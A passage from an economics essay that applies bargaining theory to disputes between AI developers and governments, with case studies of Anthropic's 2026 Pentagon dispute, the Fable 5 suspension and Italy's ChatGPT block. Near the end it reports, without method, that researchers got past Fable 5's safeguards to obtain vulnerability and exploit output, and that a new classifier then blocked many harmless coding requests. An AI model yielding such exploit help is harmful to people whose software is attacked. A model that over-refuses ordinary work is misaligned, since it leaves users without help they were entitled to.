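Because the formula depends on the difference between the two interim payoffs, a power of suspension helps the regulator only if a suspension would hurt the developer more. Suppose hospitals and ministries rely on the system, and an indefinite suspension would reduce the regulator's payoff by c. The developer then gets 50 + c/2, which is less than the 60 it would get with the system on sale only if c is below 20. If c is 30, the developer gets 65, and the regulator would do better to leave the system on sale. A developer therefore has a further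 reason to make its system hard to do without before a dispute begins.

Even with c at 10, the regulator would save money in any given round by lifting the suspension, so the developer may expect it to do so. In another of Nash's theories, the parties choose their threats before they bargain, and Binmore and colleagues point out that its conclusions make sense only if the threats are conditional commitments. A law that automatically suspends sales after a failed test, until the parties settle, would be closer to such a commitment than a power that an official can use or drop at will.

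A developer's exit option also limits what a suspension can achieve. Suppose the developer could earn 55 by leaving for another country. While the system is on sale, the developer gets 60 by staying, so the exit option is irrelevant. Without that option, a suspension would lower the developer's settlement to 50. With 55 available elsewhere, the developer can credibly threaten to leave, so it gets 55 and the suspension gains the regulator 5 instead of 10.

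Wickelgren notes that an injunction may not be fully reversible if it permanently drives customers to other suppliers. A long suspension of an AI product could have the same effect. That would leave less than 100 to divide, and the regulator would lose part of the safety spending it was trying to secure.

The same arithmetic shows whether stopping work is a useful threat. Suppose a developer is in dispute with a government customer that keeps using an existing system during the talks. If the dispute never ended, this use would be worth 40 to the customer and 20 to the developer, so the developer gets 40 of the 100. If the developer stops supplying the customer until they agree, both interim payoffs fall to zero and the developer gets 50. But if the customer's use were worth only 10, the developer would get 55 without stopping and would lose 5 by stopping. Stopping improves the developer's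 bargaining position only when the customer loses more from it than the developer does.

### Do people bargain this way?

In *An outside option experiment* (1989), Binmore, Shaked and Sutton tested the outside option principle against splitting the difference. The subjects were students at the London School of Economics who had not studied bargaining theory, so they could not simply have been reproducing a result they had learned. According to Wickelgren, the outside option principle predicted the results much better.

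People often like equal shares, so if a bargainer with an exit worth 30 settles for 50, a taste for fairness would explain the result as well as the principle does. An exit worth more than half the total is a better test, because an equal split would then leave its holder worse off than walking away. In about a quarter of the bargaining rounds in Anbarci and Feltovich (2017), one person would have received more than half the total if there was no agreement. The subjects still adjusted their behaviour less than theory predicts, although these were payoffs for failing to agree, which differ from exits that a bargainer chooses to take.

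In *A General Experiment on Bargaining in Demand Games with Outside Options*, Kahn and Murnighan (1993) varied the players' patience, their exit options, the risk that the game would end and who moved first. The data largely contradicted the theory's predictions, and the outcomes were often wasteful. Players without an exit option demanded more than they should have, and players with one seemed to expect this. However, when the theory predicted a larger difference between two versions of the game, behaviour also tended to differ more.

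A regulator could reasonably use the principle to judge which exits deserve attention and which way a suspension would push the settlement. It should be more careful with the exact figures. For example, a developer with no exit option may hold out longer than the model implies.

### When the principle fails

In the models so far, a party could leave only after refusing an offer, which gave the other side a last chance to persuade it to stay. In a 1995 model by Ponsatí and Sákovics, either party can also leave when the other refuses its offer. Cunyat (1998), in *Strategic Negotiations and Outside Options*, explains that this lets a party threaten to leave if its offer is refused. Whether the threat is credible depends on what the party expects from staying. If it expects an equally harsh ultimatum from the other side in the next round, staying would only get it the value of its exit a round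 later, so it would rather leave now. If it expects generous treatment, it would rather stay, and either expectation can be self-fulfilling.

The model therefore allows a range of settlements. With δ at 0.9 and the regulator making the first offer, a developer whose exit is worth 30 could get anything from 30 to 90, and one whose exit is worth 60 could get anything from 60 to 90. Even if leaving is worth nothing to either party, the developer could get anything from 0 to 90.

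Shaked studied a case in which only one party can leave, and only after the other has refused its offer. Part of the principle still holds in this case. If the developer is the party that can leave and the regulator makes the first offer, an exit worth less than about 43 is still irrelevant when δ is 0.9. An exit worth 60 could give the developer anything from about 67 to 90. *Opting Out* (Sloof, 2005) compared the two arrangements in the laboratory and reported results broadly in line with the theory, in which first proposers do much better if they can leave after a refusal.

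Shaked compared the ordinary arrangement to a bazaar, where a trader can shout one more offer at a customer who is walking away, and contrasted it with trading by telephone. Wickelgren argues that most legal disputes resemble the bazaar, because going to court takes time and the other side can still get in touch. A developer's permanent exit from a country would probably take long enough for a regulator to improve its offer. Cutting off access to an online system can be much faster, but it is an interim measure rather than an exit if the developer can restore access and keep negotiating.

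The value of an exit can also change over time. Cunyat describes a model by Rubio in which an exit affects the bargain if it will be good enough in any future round when its holder could take it. Suppose the developer has no exit now, but in ten rounds will be able to earn 60 elsewhere. If δ is 0.9 and the regulator makes the first offer, the developer gets 51.8 today, compared with 47.4 if it would never have an exit. When both parties will soon learn what their exits are worth, for example from a court ruling, they may prefer to wait until then to settle.

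An exit option can even hurt the party that has it. In *The Perverse Effects of Outside Options on Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, Wickelgren considers a seller who does not know how much a buyer values a good. A low-value buyer can reveal its type by responding slowly, since a high-value buyer would be keener to have the good. If the seller can give up and sell on the open market, the buyer has less scope to signal by delaying. Not every high-value buyer will then accept the seller's offer immediately, and the seller ends up worse off. Similarly, if a regulator can end the talks and license a rival, a developer that cannot afford a strict standard may be unable to prove this by waiting.

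An exit option can also hurt the buyer who has it. *Outside options, reputations, and the partial success of the Coase conjecture* (Fanning, 2022) describes a result by Board and Pycia for a seller who makes every offer and does not know what the buyer would pay. If the buyer has no exit option, the seller keeps cutting the price after each refusal. Buyers expect the cuts, so the price falls almost immediately to a low level. If every buyer has some exit worth taking, the seller can choose a high price and stick to it. A buyer who stayed for a second round would reveal that it still hoped for a bargain, but the seller would never cut the price enough to make staying worthwhile for the buyer with the least to gain. That buyer therefore leaves in the first round. The same reasoning then applies to the buyer with the next least to gain, and so on, so every buyer either accepts the first price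 or leaves. Fanning finds that the seller has less power if some bargainers might never lower their demands.

In a licensing dispute, the regulator might make all the offers while only the developer has private information. If the developer then advertises that it is free to leave, the regulator could find it easier to insist on its first demand. This depends heavily on the developer being unable to make counter-offers, which would be unusual in a long negotiation.

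### Four questions about a threat to leave

1. **Is the exit permanent?** If the party could return to the table afterwards, treat what it earns while away as an interim payoff. If leaving really would end the talks, find out whether the other side would have time to make one more offer.
2. **Is it better than settling?** For equally patient parties, the settlement without the exit is half the total plus half the difference between their interim payoffs. Compare the exit with that figure, and repeat the comparison for any later date at which a better exit might open.
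3. **Does the other side know its value?** A signed contract or a licence in another country is better evidence than a statement to the press. If the value remains private, expect delay or a fixed demand, and do not assume that the exit helps its holder.
4. **Who earns what meanwhile?** Estimate both parties' income and losses for each month of dispute, first with the system on sale and then with sales suspended. Include the losses of people who depend on the system if the regulator would have to answer for them.

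## Holding out in a dispute, and how exit options undo it

In most of the previous section's bargains, each side knew what the other would accept. In practice, when a developer says its release standard is fixed, a regulator cannot be sure whether the developer is bluffing. The claim may be true, perhaps because the developer would owe a large penalty for releasing a system that fell short.

Suppose again that the two sides have 100 to divide between profit and safety spending, and that neither gets anything until they agree. The developer insists on keeping 70, and the regulator insists on 70 for safety. Whoever gives way gets 30. If the regulator were certain that the developer would never give way, it would accept 30 at once, because waiting would only delay the payoff. So even a developer that would settle for less gains if the regulator believes it never will, and the regulator has the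 same reason to seem unwilling to move.

Economists call a bargainer that never lowers its demand an obstinate type. Such a bargainer can be rational. Fanning and Wolitzky (2020), in *Reputational Bargaining*, describe a model by Deepal Basak in which some negotiators would be worse off with any deal below a minimum that only they know. They hold out for that minimum, and ordinary negotiators, who could accept less, imitate them.

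### A war of attrition

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) worked out how long such a dispute can last and which side is likely to give way. Each side believes there is a small chance that the other is obstinate. An ordinary party can also hold out, and its only real decision is when to concede (accept the other side's demand in full).

For an ordinary party, offering to split the 100 equally is no better than conceding. The offer would reveal that it was flexible, while the other side might still be obstinate and could go on insisting on 70 and wait. Abreu and Gul show that if both sides can make offers frequently, the first party to reveal its flexibility concedes almost immediately afterwards.

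Let a_D and a_R be the shares that the developer and the regulator demand, and r_D and r_R the rates at which they discount the future. The developer could concede now and get 1 − a_R. Waiting costs it the interest on that amount, r_D(1 − a_R) a month. If the regulator concedes first, the developer gets a_D instead, a gain of a_D + a_R − 1. Let λ_R be the rate at which the regulator concedes. The developer is indifferent between waiting and conceding if

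r_D(1 − a_R) = λ_R(a_D + a_R − 1)

which gives

λ_R = r_D(1 − a_R) / (a_D + a_R − 1)

The developer would certainly wait if the regulator conceded faster than this, and an ordinary developer would give up at once if the regulator conceded more slowly. Swapping the labels in the formula gives the developer's rate, λ_D. If both sides demand 0.7 and discount the future at 10 percent a month, each concedes at a rate of 0.1 × 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.075 a month.

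Only ordinary parties concede, so the longer a party holds out, the more likely it is to be obstinate. If this probability starts at z, it reaches z × e^(λt) after t months, and it reaches 1 at

T = −ln(z) / λ

If each side has a 5 percent chance of being obstinate at the start, T is about 40 months. By then every ordinary party has conceded. The dispute continues forever if both sides are obstinate, which happens in 1 of 400 cases.

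| Months since the dispute began | Chance that a party still holding out is obstinate | Chance that the dispute is still running |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 100% |
| 6 | 8% | 41% |
| 12 | 12% | 17% |
| 24 | 30% | 3% |
| 40 | 100% | 0.25% |

Most disputes end much sooner than 40 months. The two sides together concede at a rate of 0.15 a month, so half of all disputes end within five months. At a discount rate of 0.10, the surplus of 100 is worth on average 0.15/(0.15 + 0.10) of its full value, or 60, so delay still destroys 40 percent of it. Each side expects 30, the same as it would have got by conceding on the first day.

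Making obstinacy rarer does not reduce this loss if both sides still demand 70. With a 1 percent chance of obstinacy instead of 5 percent, each side still expects 30, and the dispute can last 61 months.

### What a reputation is worth

Neither side gains from holding out in this example because their reputations are equal. Suppose instead that the regulator has a 10 percent chance of being obstinate, while the developer's chance is still 5 percent. If neither conceded at the start, the regulator would prove itself obstinate after about 31 months and the developer only after 40. Abreu and Gul show that this cannot happen, because an ordinary developer would concede immediately at month 31. An ordinary regulator would expect this and stop conceding shortly before, which would leave the developer with no reason to wait until then.

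Both reputations must therefore reach certainty at the same time, so the developer's has to catch up. The developer concedes on the first day with a probability of one half. If it does not, the chance that it is obstinate doubles to 10 percent, matching the regulator's. The regulator's expected payoff is 50, because it gets 70 half the time and 30 otherwise, while the developer's is 30. The regulator thus gains 20 from starting out 5 percentage points more likely than the developer to be obstinate.

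A smaller demand also makes a bargainer stronger. Suppose both sides have a 5 percent chance of being obstinate and the regulator asks for 60 instead of 70. By waiting, the developer now forgoes interest on 40 and can gain only 30 more, so it has about a 53 percent chance of conceding on the first day. The regulator expects about 46 and the developer 40, so both do better than when the regulator asked for 70. This assumes that a regulator who asks for 60 is as likely to be obstinate as one who asks for 70.

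If both sides can choose from many possible demands and obstinacy is very rare, this advantage of moderation leads them to ask for about what they would get in ordinary haggling, and the delay disappears. If they are equally patient, that is 50 each. Long disputes arise when the only believable fixed positions are far apart.

### Why an exit ends the pretence

Compte and Jehiel (2002), in *On the Role of Outside Options in Bargaining with Obstinate Parties*, showed that the option to leave can remove the reason for bluffing. Suppose either side can end the talks for good, leaving each with 35. By the outside option principle, this is too little to change an ordinary settlement of 50, but it is more than the 30 a party gets by conceding to a demand for 70.

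An ordinary developer would therefore leave rather than concede to that demand, and so would an ordinary regulator. A party that pretends to be obstinate can no longer win 70. It only drives the other side away and ends up with 35, so it does better to reveal that it is flexible and settle for about 50. If ordinary parties never demand 70, anyone who does must be obstinate, so the other side leaves immediately.

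Compte and Jehiel prove that this is the only equilibrium, and that in it each ordinary party reveals itself as soon as possible. A similar result holds if the exit might only become available later, or if only one side has an exit.

When exits are worth 35, an ordinary party facing a 5 percent chance that the other side is obstinate expects to get about 49, compared with 30 in the war of attrition. Somebody leaves in fewer than one dispute in ten. Exits help mostly in disputes where nobody uses them, because they make bluffing pointless.

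An exit option protects a side only if it is worth more than what that side would get by accepting the demand a bluffer might copy. A demand for 60 leaves the other side 40, so an exit worth 35 is no protection. If both sides might obstinately demand 60, the war of attrition returns in a milder form. It can last about 15 months, and each side expects 40. Fanning and Wolitzky consider Compte and Jehiel's point most significant when there are only a few kinds of obstinate bargainer and their demands are fairly aggressive.

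An exit is also worth less if it leads to another similar negotiation. Fanning and Wolitzky describe a model by Atakan and Ekmekci in which firms and workers who give up on each other return to a market and look for new partners, some of whom are obstinate too. Even when finding a new partner takes almost no time, holding out still reduces what the two sides get. If both sides demand 70, each pair would together get only 60 of the 100. A developer that leaves one country for another may meet a regulator with an equally firm opening position.

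### Claiming that a release standard is fixed

A developer that refuses to spend more than 30 on safety may eventually get a regulator with no alternative to give in. But if the regulator could license a rival and valued that option at 35, the developer would lose its licence by refusing. Similarly, a developer that refuses to release a system before it passes a strict test can lose a customer who has another good supplier.

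This hurts a developer whose standard really is fixed. The customer leaves immediately, because it has no reason to stay and find out whether the developer is bluffing. A sincere commitment to a strict standard is therefore most expensive where rivals are good substitutes.

However, a developer's conduct in a dispute is better evidence of sincerity when the other side can easily leave. Bluffing is then not worthwhile, so a developer that insists anyway probably means it. If the other side cannot leave, bluffers and sincere developers both hold out, and a year of holding out raises the probability of sincerity only from 5 percent to 12 percent. Someone deciding whether to rely on a developer's standard should look for disputes in which the developer risked losing the deal.

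A sincere developer would also like to prove that it is bound by its commitment. In Basak's model, evidence that fully reveals each side's private minimum leads to immediate agreement, but partial evidence can make the outcome worse. This is a reason to publish the whole contract that penalises a developer for lowering its standard, rather than a summary that leaves room for doubt.

A regulator that calls its standard non-negotiable must also leave the developer more than it could earn elsewhere. If the developer could earn 35 in another country, a rigid demand for 70 leaves it only 30, so it moves, and the regulator loses both the system and the safety spending. A demand for 60 leaves the developer 40, which gives it a reason to stay, and the regulator can still gain from looking firm.

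The regulator's claim is weaker if the system stays on sale during the dispute. If sales bring the developer 1 a month until the two sides agree, waiting costs the developer 2 a month instead of 3, and the regulator's reputation grows more slowly. With equal initial reputations and demands of 70, the regulator concedes on the first day with a probability of about 63 percent, and the developer expects 55. Suspending sales would reduce the developer's expected payoff to 30. But the regulator would still expect only 30, because the suspension makes the two sides equally strong and much of the gain is lost to delay. Unlike in ordinary haggling, a suspension helps the regulator here only if it makes the regulator the stronger party.

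### A laboratory test

Heggedal, Helland and Knutsen (2022), in *The Power of Outside Options in the Presence of Obstinate Types*, tested these predictions on 392 people, mostly students, in Oslo and Copenhagen. Pairs took turns making offers on how to split a sum that shrank by 10 percent after each round. In some sessions, participants knew they had a one-in-four chance of facing a computer that always demanded 70 percent. In some sessions, with or without computers, either side could end the talks. Each would then get a third of what remained, which was slightly more than the computer would leave them but well below an ordinary settlement.

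| Behaviour of the human bargainers | No exit | Exit worth a third |
|---|---|---|
| Opened by demanding 70 percent, computers present | 45% | 13% |
| Average delay when two people met, computers present | 1.6 rounds | 0.3 rounds |
| Opened by demanding more than two thirds, no computers | 11% | 10% |

With computers present, the exit option had the effect Compte and Jehiel predicted. Many people copied the computer when their opponent could not leave, but few did when their opponent could. Even after excluding each person's first three games to allow for learning, the experimenters found that about one person in ten kept making very high demands even when these usually failed. They concluded that these people were genuinely stubborn.

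Without computers, the exit made almost no difference to opening demands. There was still a stubborn minority, but hardly anyone imitated it, even when there was no exit. Heggedal and colleagues suggest that people imitate obstinacy only when they share an idea of what an obstinate bargainer would demand. They did not measure these beliefs directly. But when they told people after each game whether the opponent had been human, people copied the computer just as often, which suggests that their main reason was not to keep opponents from finding out they were human.

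The exit also did not reduce the overall loss. With computers present, pairs of people with an exit lost 11 percent of the sum on average. This differed by 2 percentage points from the loss for pairs without an exit, which could easily be chance. Pairs with an exit agreed faster, but people took the exit too often. Some rejected offers worth more than a third of the sum, apparently because they preferred a third each to getting less than their opponent.

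Developers and regulators rarely know how many of their opponents will refuse to budge, or what demand those opponents will hold to. A well-known published standard might give them a common reference point, much as the computer's fixed demand did. Without one, a good exit option may not moderate opening demands, but it may still shorten a dispute, since it reduced delay even in the sessions without computers. Even then, a developer may reject some offers that are better than leaving, and so may a regulator's own officials.

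### Fighting one dispute to win the next

Exit options can make a party more stubborn when it expects many similar disputes. *Gambling Reputation* (Lee and Liu, 2010) models a firm that faces one claimant after another. The firm knows whether it is responsible for the harm, but the claimants do not. Whenever the firm rejects a claimant's demand, a court decides who is right, sometimes mistakenly, and later claimants can see the ruling.

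If claimants already think the firm is probably innocent, they ask for little and the firm settles. If they are less certain, even a responsible firm may fight every case, hoping that a few lucky rulings will improve its reputation. If they strongly suspect the firm, a responsible one sometimes settles and sometimes fights. Lee and Liu compare this with the drug company Merck, which initially contested every case. It lost the first in 2005, with a verdict of $253 million, but won most of the cases over the next two years. It then settled 27,000 others for $4.85 billion, far less than experts had predicted.

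A developer accused of releasing unsafe systems could have a similar reason to contest each finding, even if taking any single dispute to a ruling was a poor choice. As the court in the model becomes more accurate, the chance that a responsible firm can build a good reputation falls towards zero. Accurate independent testing would similarly make contesting findings less attractive to the developer.

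A party may also resist a small concession because it sets a precedent. In Pei's *Commitment, Conflict, and Status Quo in Bargaining* (2025), each division becomes the default for the next round, and either side can bind itself to a demand at a cost. Pei shows that when both sides are patient and this cost is small, they can settle into insisting on an equal share almost every time, even though winning more now would improve a side's default in later rounds. A developer's refusal to weaken its standard for one model could therefore be a way to keep terms stable for later models, although Pei's model also allows other outcomes.

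### When either side can ask for a ruling

A court or arbitrator can weaken the party that has access to it. *Reputational Bargaining with Ultimatum Opportunities* (Ekmekci and Zhang, 2021) studies disputes in which a party with a justified claim never concedes and goes to court as soon as its evidence is ready. A party without evidence can bluff by threatening to go to court. The other side must then give in or pay for a decision by the court, which can tell whether the claim is justified.

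In this model, a party's reputation depends partly on what it does not do. If a justified developer would probably have gone to court by now, a developer that hasn't looks less convincing. The delay matters little if evidence usually takes a long time to collect. If a bluffing party would threaten court more often than a justified one, each month without a threat improves a party's reputation. Access to a ruling can therefore help or hurt the party that has it.

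Suppose justified claims are very rare and many different demands are possible. Both sides discount the future at 10 percent a month, and only the developer can go to court. Without the court, each side gets 50 percent. If a justified developer's evidence becomes ready at a rate of 20 percent a month, the developer bargains as if 20 percent were its discount rate, and its share falls to 0.1/(0.2 + 0.1), or about 33 percent. If the evidence becomes ready at a rate below 10 percent a month, the court doesn't change the split.

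Quick access for both sides can be even worse. Ekmekci and Zhang find that it may allow equilibria in which neither side's reputation becomes strong enough to end the dispute, which can then go on forever. A rule that lets either side demand an independent safety test at any time could therefore prolong a disagreement about release. If the test had a fixed date, neither side would choose when to ask for it, so each could infer less from the other's silence.

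### One reputation and several opponents

A large developer will often negotiate with several governments at once. If it gives way to one, the others learn that its standard was not fixed. *Reputational Spillovers* (Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser, 2026) extends Abreu and Gul's model to this situation. A central party has separate disputes with two opponents, everyone can see any concession, and the central party is obstinate in both disputes or in neither.

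The central party never does better than it would in two unconnected disputes, and it can do worse. The connection affects payoffs only if one of the opponents is more likely to be obstinate than anyone else. That opponent waits at first, while the central party and the weaker opponent try to outlast each other. If the central party concedes to one opponent, it concedes to both, so every month of waiting delays two settlements, even though only the weaker opponent might give in at this stage. The central party will therefore keep waiting only if the weaker opponent concedes faster than it would in a separate dispute.

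This helps the weaker opponent, because its reputation also grows faster if it keeps holding out. It has less need to concede on the first day, and the central party may have to do so instead. If the central party's initial reputation lies between those of its two opponents, the central party and the stronger opponent both lose, and the weaker opponent gains. The weaker opponent gains most when more is at stake in the other dispute. For example, a small country negotiating with a developer over a release standard could get better terms because the developer is also in a larger dispute with a more stubborn government.

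The developer could try to settle with one government in secret. Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser consider what happens if the remaining opponent learns that the central party has reached an agreement, but not who conceded. The news alone makes the central party look more flexible, and it may then have to concede immediately in its dispute with that opponent.

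## Applying the tests to disputes between developers and governments

In February 2026, the US Department of Defense gave Anthropic three days to drop two limits on the military use of its Claude models. Anthropic refused, and the president ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. In June, a government order led Anthropic to take its newest public model offline. That dispute ended in under three weeks, after Anthropic added a safeguard and made several promises.

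The same developer held out against the same government in one dispute and settled in the other. The theory can explain both results, though each could have other explanations. Two European cases show how the size of a market affects the bargain.

### Two limits on military use

The fullest account of the first dispute is the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California, which relies mostly on undisputed facts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use it for work such as offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare.

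In autumn 2025, the department demanded permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of its restrictions but kept these two, saying that Claude was not safe for either purpose. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier.

On 24 February, Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had "many other vendors to choose from". He said that if the company did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label for suppliers that might compromise military systems, and stop it from working with the department's partners or any other agency. He might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

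The next day, President Trump ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving the department and other agencies already using it six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal designation is dated 3 March. On the morning of 4 March, the department's negotiator, Emil Michael, emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract: "I think we are very close here."

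Anthropic and the Department of War did not reach a deal. The department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* later announced agreements with eight other companies, including OpenAI, Google and SpaceX, for "lawful operational use" of their systems on classified networks. The Office of Senator Warren's *Letter to DoD re AI contracts* (2026) dates the announcement to 1 May. DW attributed Anthropic's absence to the dispute over limits.

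### What the rival suppliers changed

The department had alternatives to Anthropic before the dispute began. In July 2025, it awarded contracts worth up to $200 million to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, according to AFN's *Минобороны США выделило $200 млн американским ИИ-стартапам*.

An example with invented numbers shows why this mattered. Suppose Claude is worth 80 to the department without the limits and 60 with them, and a rival's system without limits is worth 70. If switching costs 20, leaving is worth only 50, so the department does better to accept the limits. If the rival already has a contract and access to the department's networks, switching may cost only 5. Leaving is then worth 65, which is more than staying, even though the rival's system is not as good as Claude without the limits. To keep its customer, Anthropic must offer something worth at least 5 more, such as a lower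 price or a narrower limit.

Anthropic could also afford to lose the contract. Spread evenly over two years, the $200 million ceiling is $25 million a quarter, or about 0.2 percent of the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. If the department would rather use a rival model than Claude with limits, and Anthropic would rather lose the contract than remove them, no agreement would have suited both. The theory predicts that they would part ways, and Amodei's offer to help the department switch is consistent with that.

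It is harder to explain why the department did more than leave. Anthropic's rivals may not yet have been good substitutes. Hegseth had praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities", and Anthropic was the first leading AI company to deploy models on classified government networks, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. Washington Examiner's *Pentagon signs deal with six top AI companies for classified work* (2026) reported that the department already used OpenAI's and SpaceX's tools, but that the May agreements allowed wider use. If switching was still difficult in February, a threat to leave would have been weak. Threatening Anthropic's other business put much more pressure on the company, which estimated that the full ban could cut its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars".

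The department may also have considered that an exception for Anthropic would give its other suppliers a reason to ask for their own. A memorandum of 9 January had already required an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract. *When the Court Said Orwellian* argues from this that the ultimatum carried out an existing strategy, and notes that Anthropic's competitors had already accepted the terms.

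Judges have disagreed about the government's motive. The California court ruled on 27 August that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for publicly criticising it. In a separate case under a different law, the federal appeals court in Washington concluded on 25 September that Anthropic was excluded because it refused a contract term and that its advocacy played no part, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*.

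If the appeals court is right, the department's own exclusion of Anthropic looks much like a customer choosing another supplier. The publicity mattered as well as the limits if the California court is right. The California judge thought the department might plausibly have made a quiet deal with Anthropic after punishing it in public. A public refusal is more credible than a private one because backing down would be embarrassing, but it also makes giving way more embarrassing for the other side.

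### Who lost while the dispute continued

The department could go on using Claude during the phase-out, and Trump threatened Anthropic with "major civil and criminal consequences" if it did not help. In any case, the US District Court for the Northern District of California found it undisputed that Anthropic cannot access, alter or shut down a model once it is on the department's systems. A developer that hands over a working copy of its model can refuse to supply the next one but can no longer threaten to suspend the copy in use.

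Anthropic's losses began at once. The government's central purchasing agency ended a contract that had made Claude available to all three branches, according to the company's complaint, reprinted in *Anthropic Sues over Supply Chain Risk Designation*. More than a hundred business customers asked what the ban would mean for them, and one partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration.

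The courts then ruled differently on the threats. On 26 March, the California court blocked the government-wide ban and the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic, after the company argued that it could lose billions, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). The court left the department free to choose other suppliers. In April, the appeals court refused to suspend the department's separate exclusion order, and in September it upheld the order. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the department can therefore keep removing Claude and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but that the ruling does not exclude Anthropic from the rest of the government.

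This could still change, because on 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because since 2018 it has reversed several rulings that favoured the executive.

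For now, a developer that refuses a government customer in similar circumstances should expect to lose that customer. It has some protection against losing its other customers, although Anthropic had to wait almost a month for that protection.

### Was Anthropic bluffing?

Anthropic kept its two limits after hearing that the department had other suppliers, and after a threat to its wider business. This is some evidence that the company meant what it said, because bluffing makes little sense against a customer that can easily leave.

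However, Anthropic may have expected to gain from a public stand. In his memorandum recommending the designation, Michael accused the company of using the talks for its "own public relations". Anthropic may also have expected the courts to block the ban, as they partly did, or the department to back down. The billions at risk therefore overstate what it expected to lose by keeping to its principles.

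The government had its own reasons to take a refusal seriously. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* argues that a supplier that can withhold important technology or set conditions on its use can create an operational risk without intending sabotage. The appeals court's majority went further and held that restrictions trained into Claude can make it a supply chain risk, whatever Anthropic's motive. A more credible refusal therefore gives a developer's customers a stronger reason to keep a second supplier ready.

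This remedy is weaker when a product has no close substitutes. In April, Anthropic announced Mythos, a model with unusual skill at finding software vulnerabilities. Within weeks, its executives and senior White House officials were discussing collaboration. According to news reports cited by the California court, NASA and the National Security Agency, which is part of the defence department, had begun deploying the model. The government may have been more accommodating because nobody else offered anything as good. But the injunction had also just removed the wider ban, and different officials may have wanted different things.

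### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026 and gave a few trusted partners Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards. On 12 June, the US government imposed export controls on both models. It had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got around Fable 5's safeguards and had the model identify software vulnerabilities. In one case, Fable 5 also wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

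The Tech Outlook's *Anthropic suspends access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the order barred foreign nationals from using the models, wherever they lived, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company cut everyone off because it could not check users' nationality in real time. The complete shutdown was therefore Anthropic's way of carrying out a restriction the government had chosen. The Geek's *Claude Fable 5 возвращается* reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply. Willison (2026), who was running a script that called the model once a minute, lost access at 9:59 p.m. Eastern time.

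The government lifted the controls on Fable 5 on 30 June, and the model returned the next day, after about 18 days offline. Anthropic had not changed the underlying model. It had trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, which blocked the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases. It also promised to:

- give the government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards,
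- report significant jailbreaks (ways around a model's safeguards) and misuse quickly,
- provide staff and computing power for joint research, and
- work towards a shared voluntary standard for the industry.

The theory predicts a quick settlement here because the suspension reduced Anthropic's earnings during the talks and the government could lift it as soon as the two sides agreed. Moving sales abroad would not have helped, because the order covered foreign nationals everywhere. Anthropic therefore had a strong reason to offer terms, even though it thought the case against the model was weak. Anthropic said every model it tested, including its much less capable Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

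The timing probably made the order easier to impose. Few customers could have come to depend on a three-day-old model, and Anthropic's older models were still on sale. Both sides therefore lost less than they would have a year later.

The government's gains are less clear. Anthropic wrote that the Commerce Department's testing centre had examined both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If so, the new classifier may have added little safety. The government may have gained more from Anthropic's promises. The Geek cites a Politico report that the controls ended after Anthropic agreed to detect risks better, cooperate on releases and report malicious activity. But some of this continued nearly two years of earlier work with the government, so the suspension cannot have produced all of it.

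Users bore part of the burden because the new classifier blocked more harmless coding requests and sent them to an older model. IBTimes UK's *Do Not Small Talk Me, I'm Expensive, I'm Paranoid* reported that the testing group BridgeMind saw Fable 5's debugging score fall from 86.2 to 25.9 after its return, though nobody had independently verified this.

Anthropic refused in February but settled in June. Money may explain part of the difference, because the suspension hurt its commercial business directly, while the defence contract was a tiny part of its revenue. But the February ban also threatened billions, so money cannot be the whole explanation. The government's requests also differed. It asked for fewer limits in February and stronger safeguards in June, and a company that presents itself as careful would find the second request much easier to grant. Two disputes are too few to separate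 these explanations.

Mythos 5 also returned to some American organisations on 26 June, four days before the government lifted the controls on Fable 5. The government may have been more concerned about losing a tool for cyber defence, or it may have thought vetted users less risky. The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026) reported that Mythos 5 was still limited to vetted American organisations after the relaunch.

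### Italy and the value of leaving one country

*Fable's Return and Fallout* calls the June order the first government intervention to suspend general access to a model. Italy's data protection authority had taken a similar step within the country's borders three years earlier, when it ordered OpenAI on 30 March 2023 to stop processing Italian users' data. The authority saw no legal basis for collecting personal data on a large scale to train the models behind ChatGPT, and objected that OpenAI did not check users' ages. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT in Italy.

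In April, the authority listed the changes it wanted made by the end of the month. OpenAI restored the service on 28 April after adding clearer privacy information, a way for people to object to the use of their data for training, and an age check.

Italy was a small part of OpenAI's market, so the company could have stayed out. But the same data protection law applies throughout the EU, and European authorities set up a joint task force on ChatGPT that April. Staying out of Italy would probably have led to the same dispute with more countries, so it would have gained OpenAI little.

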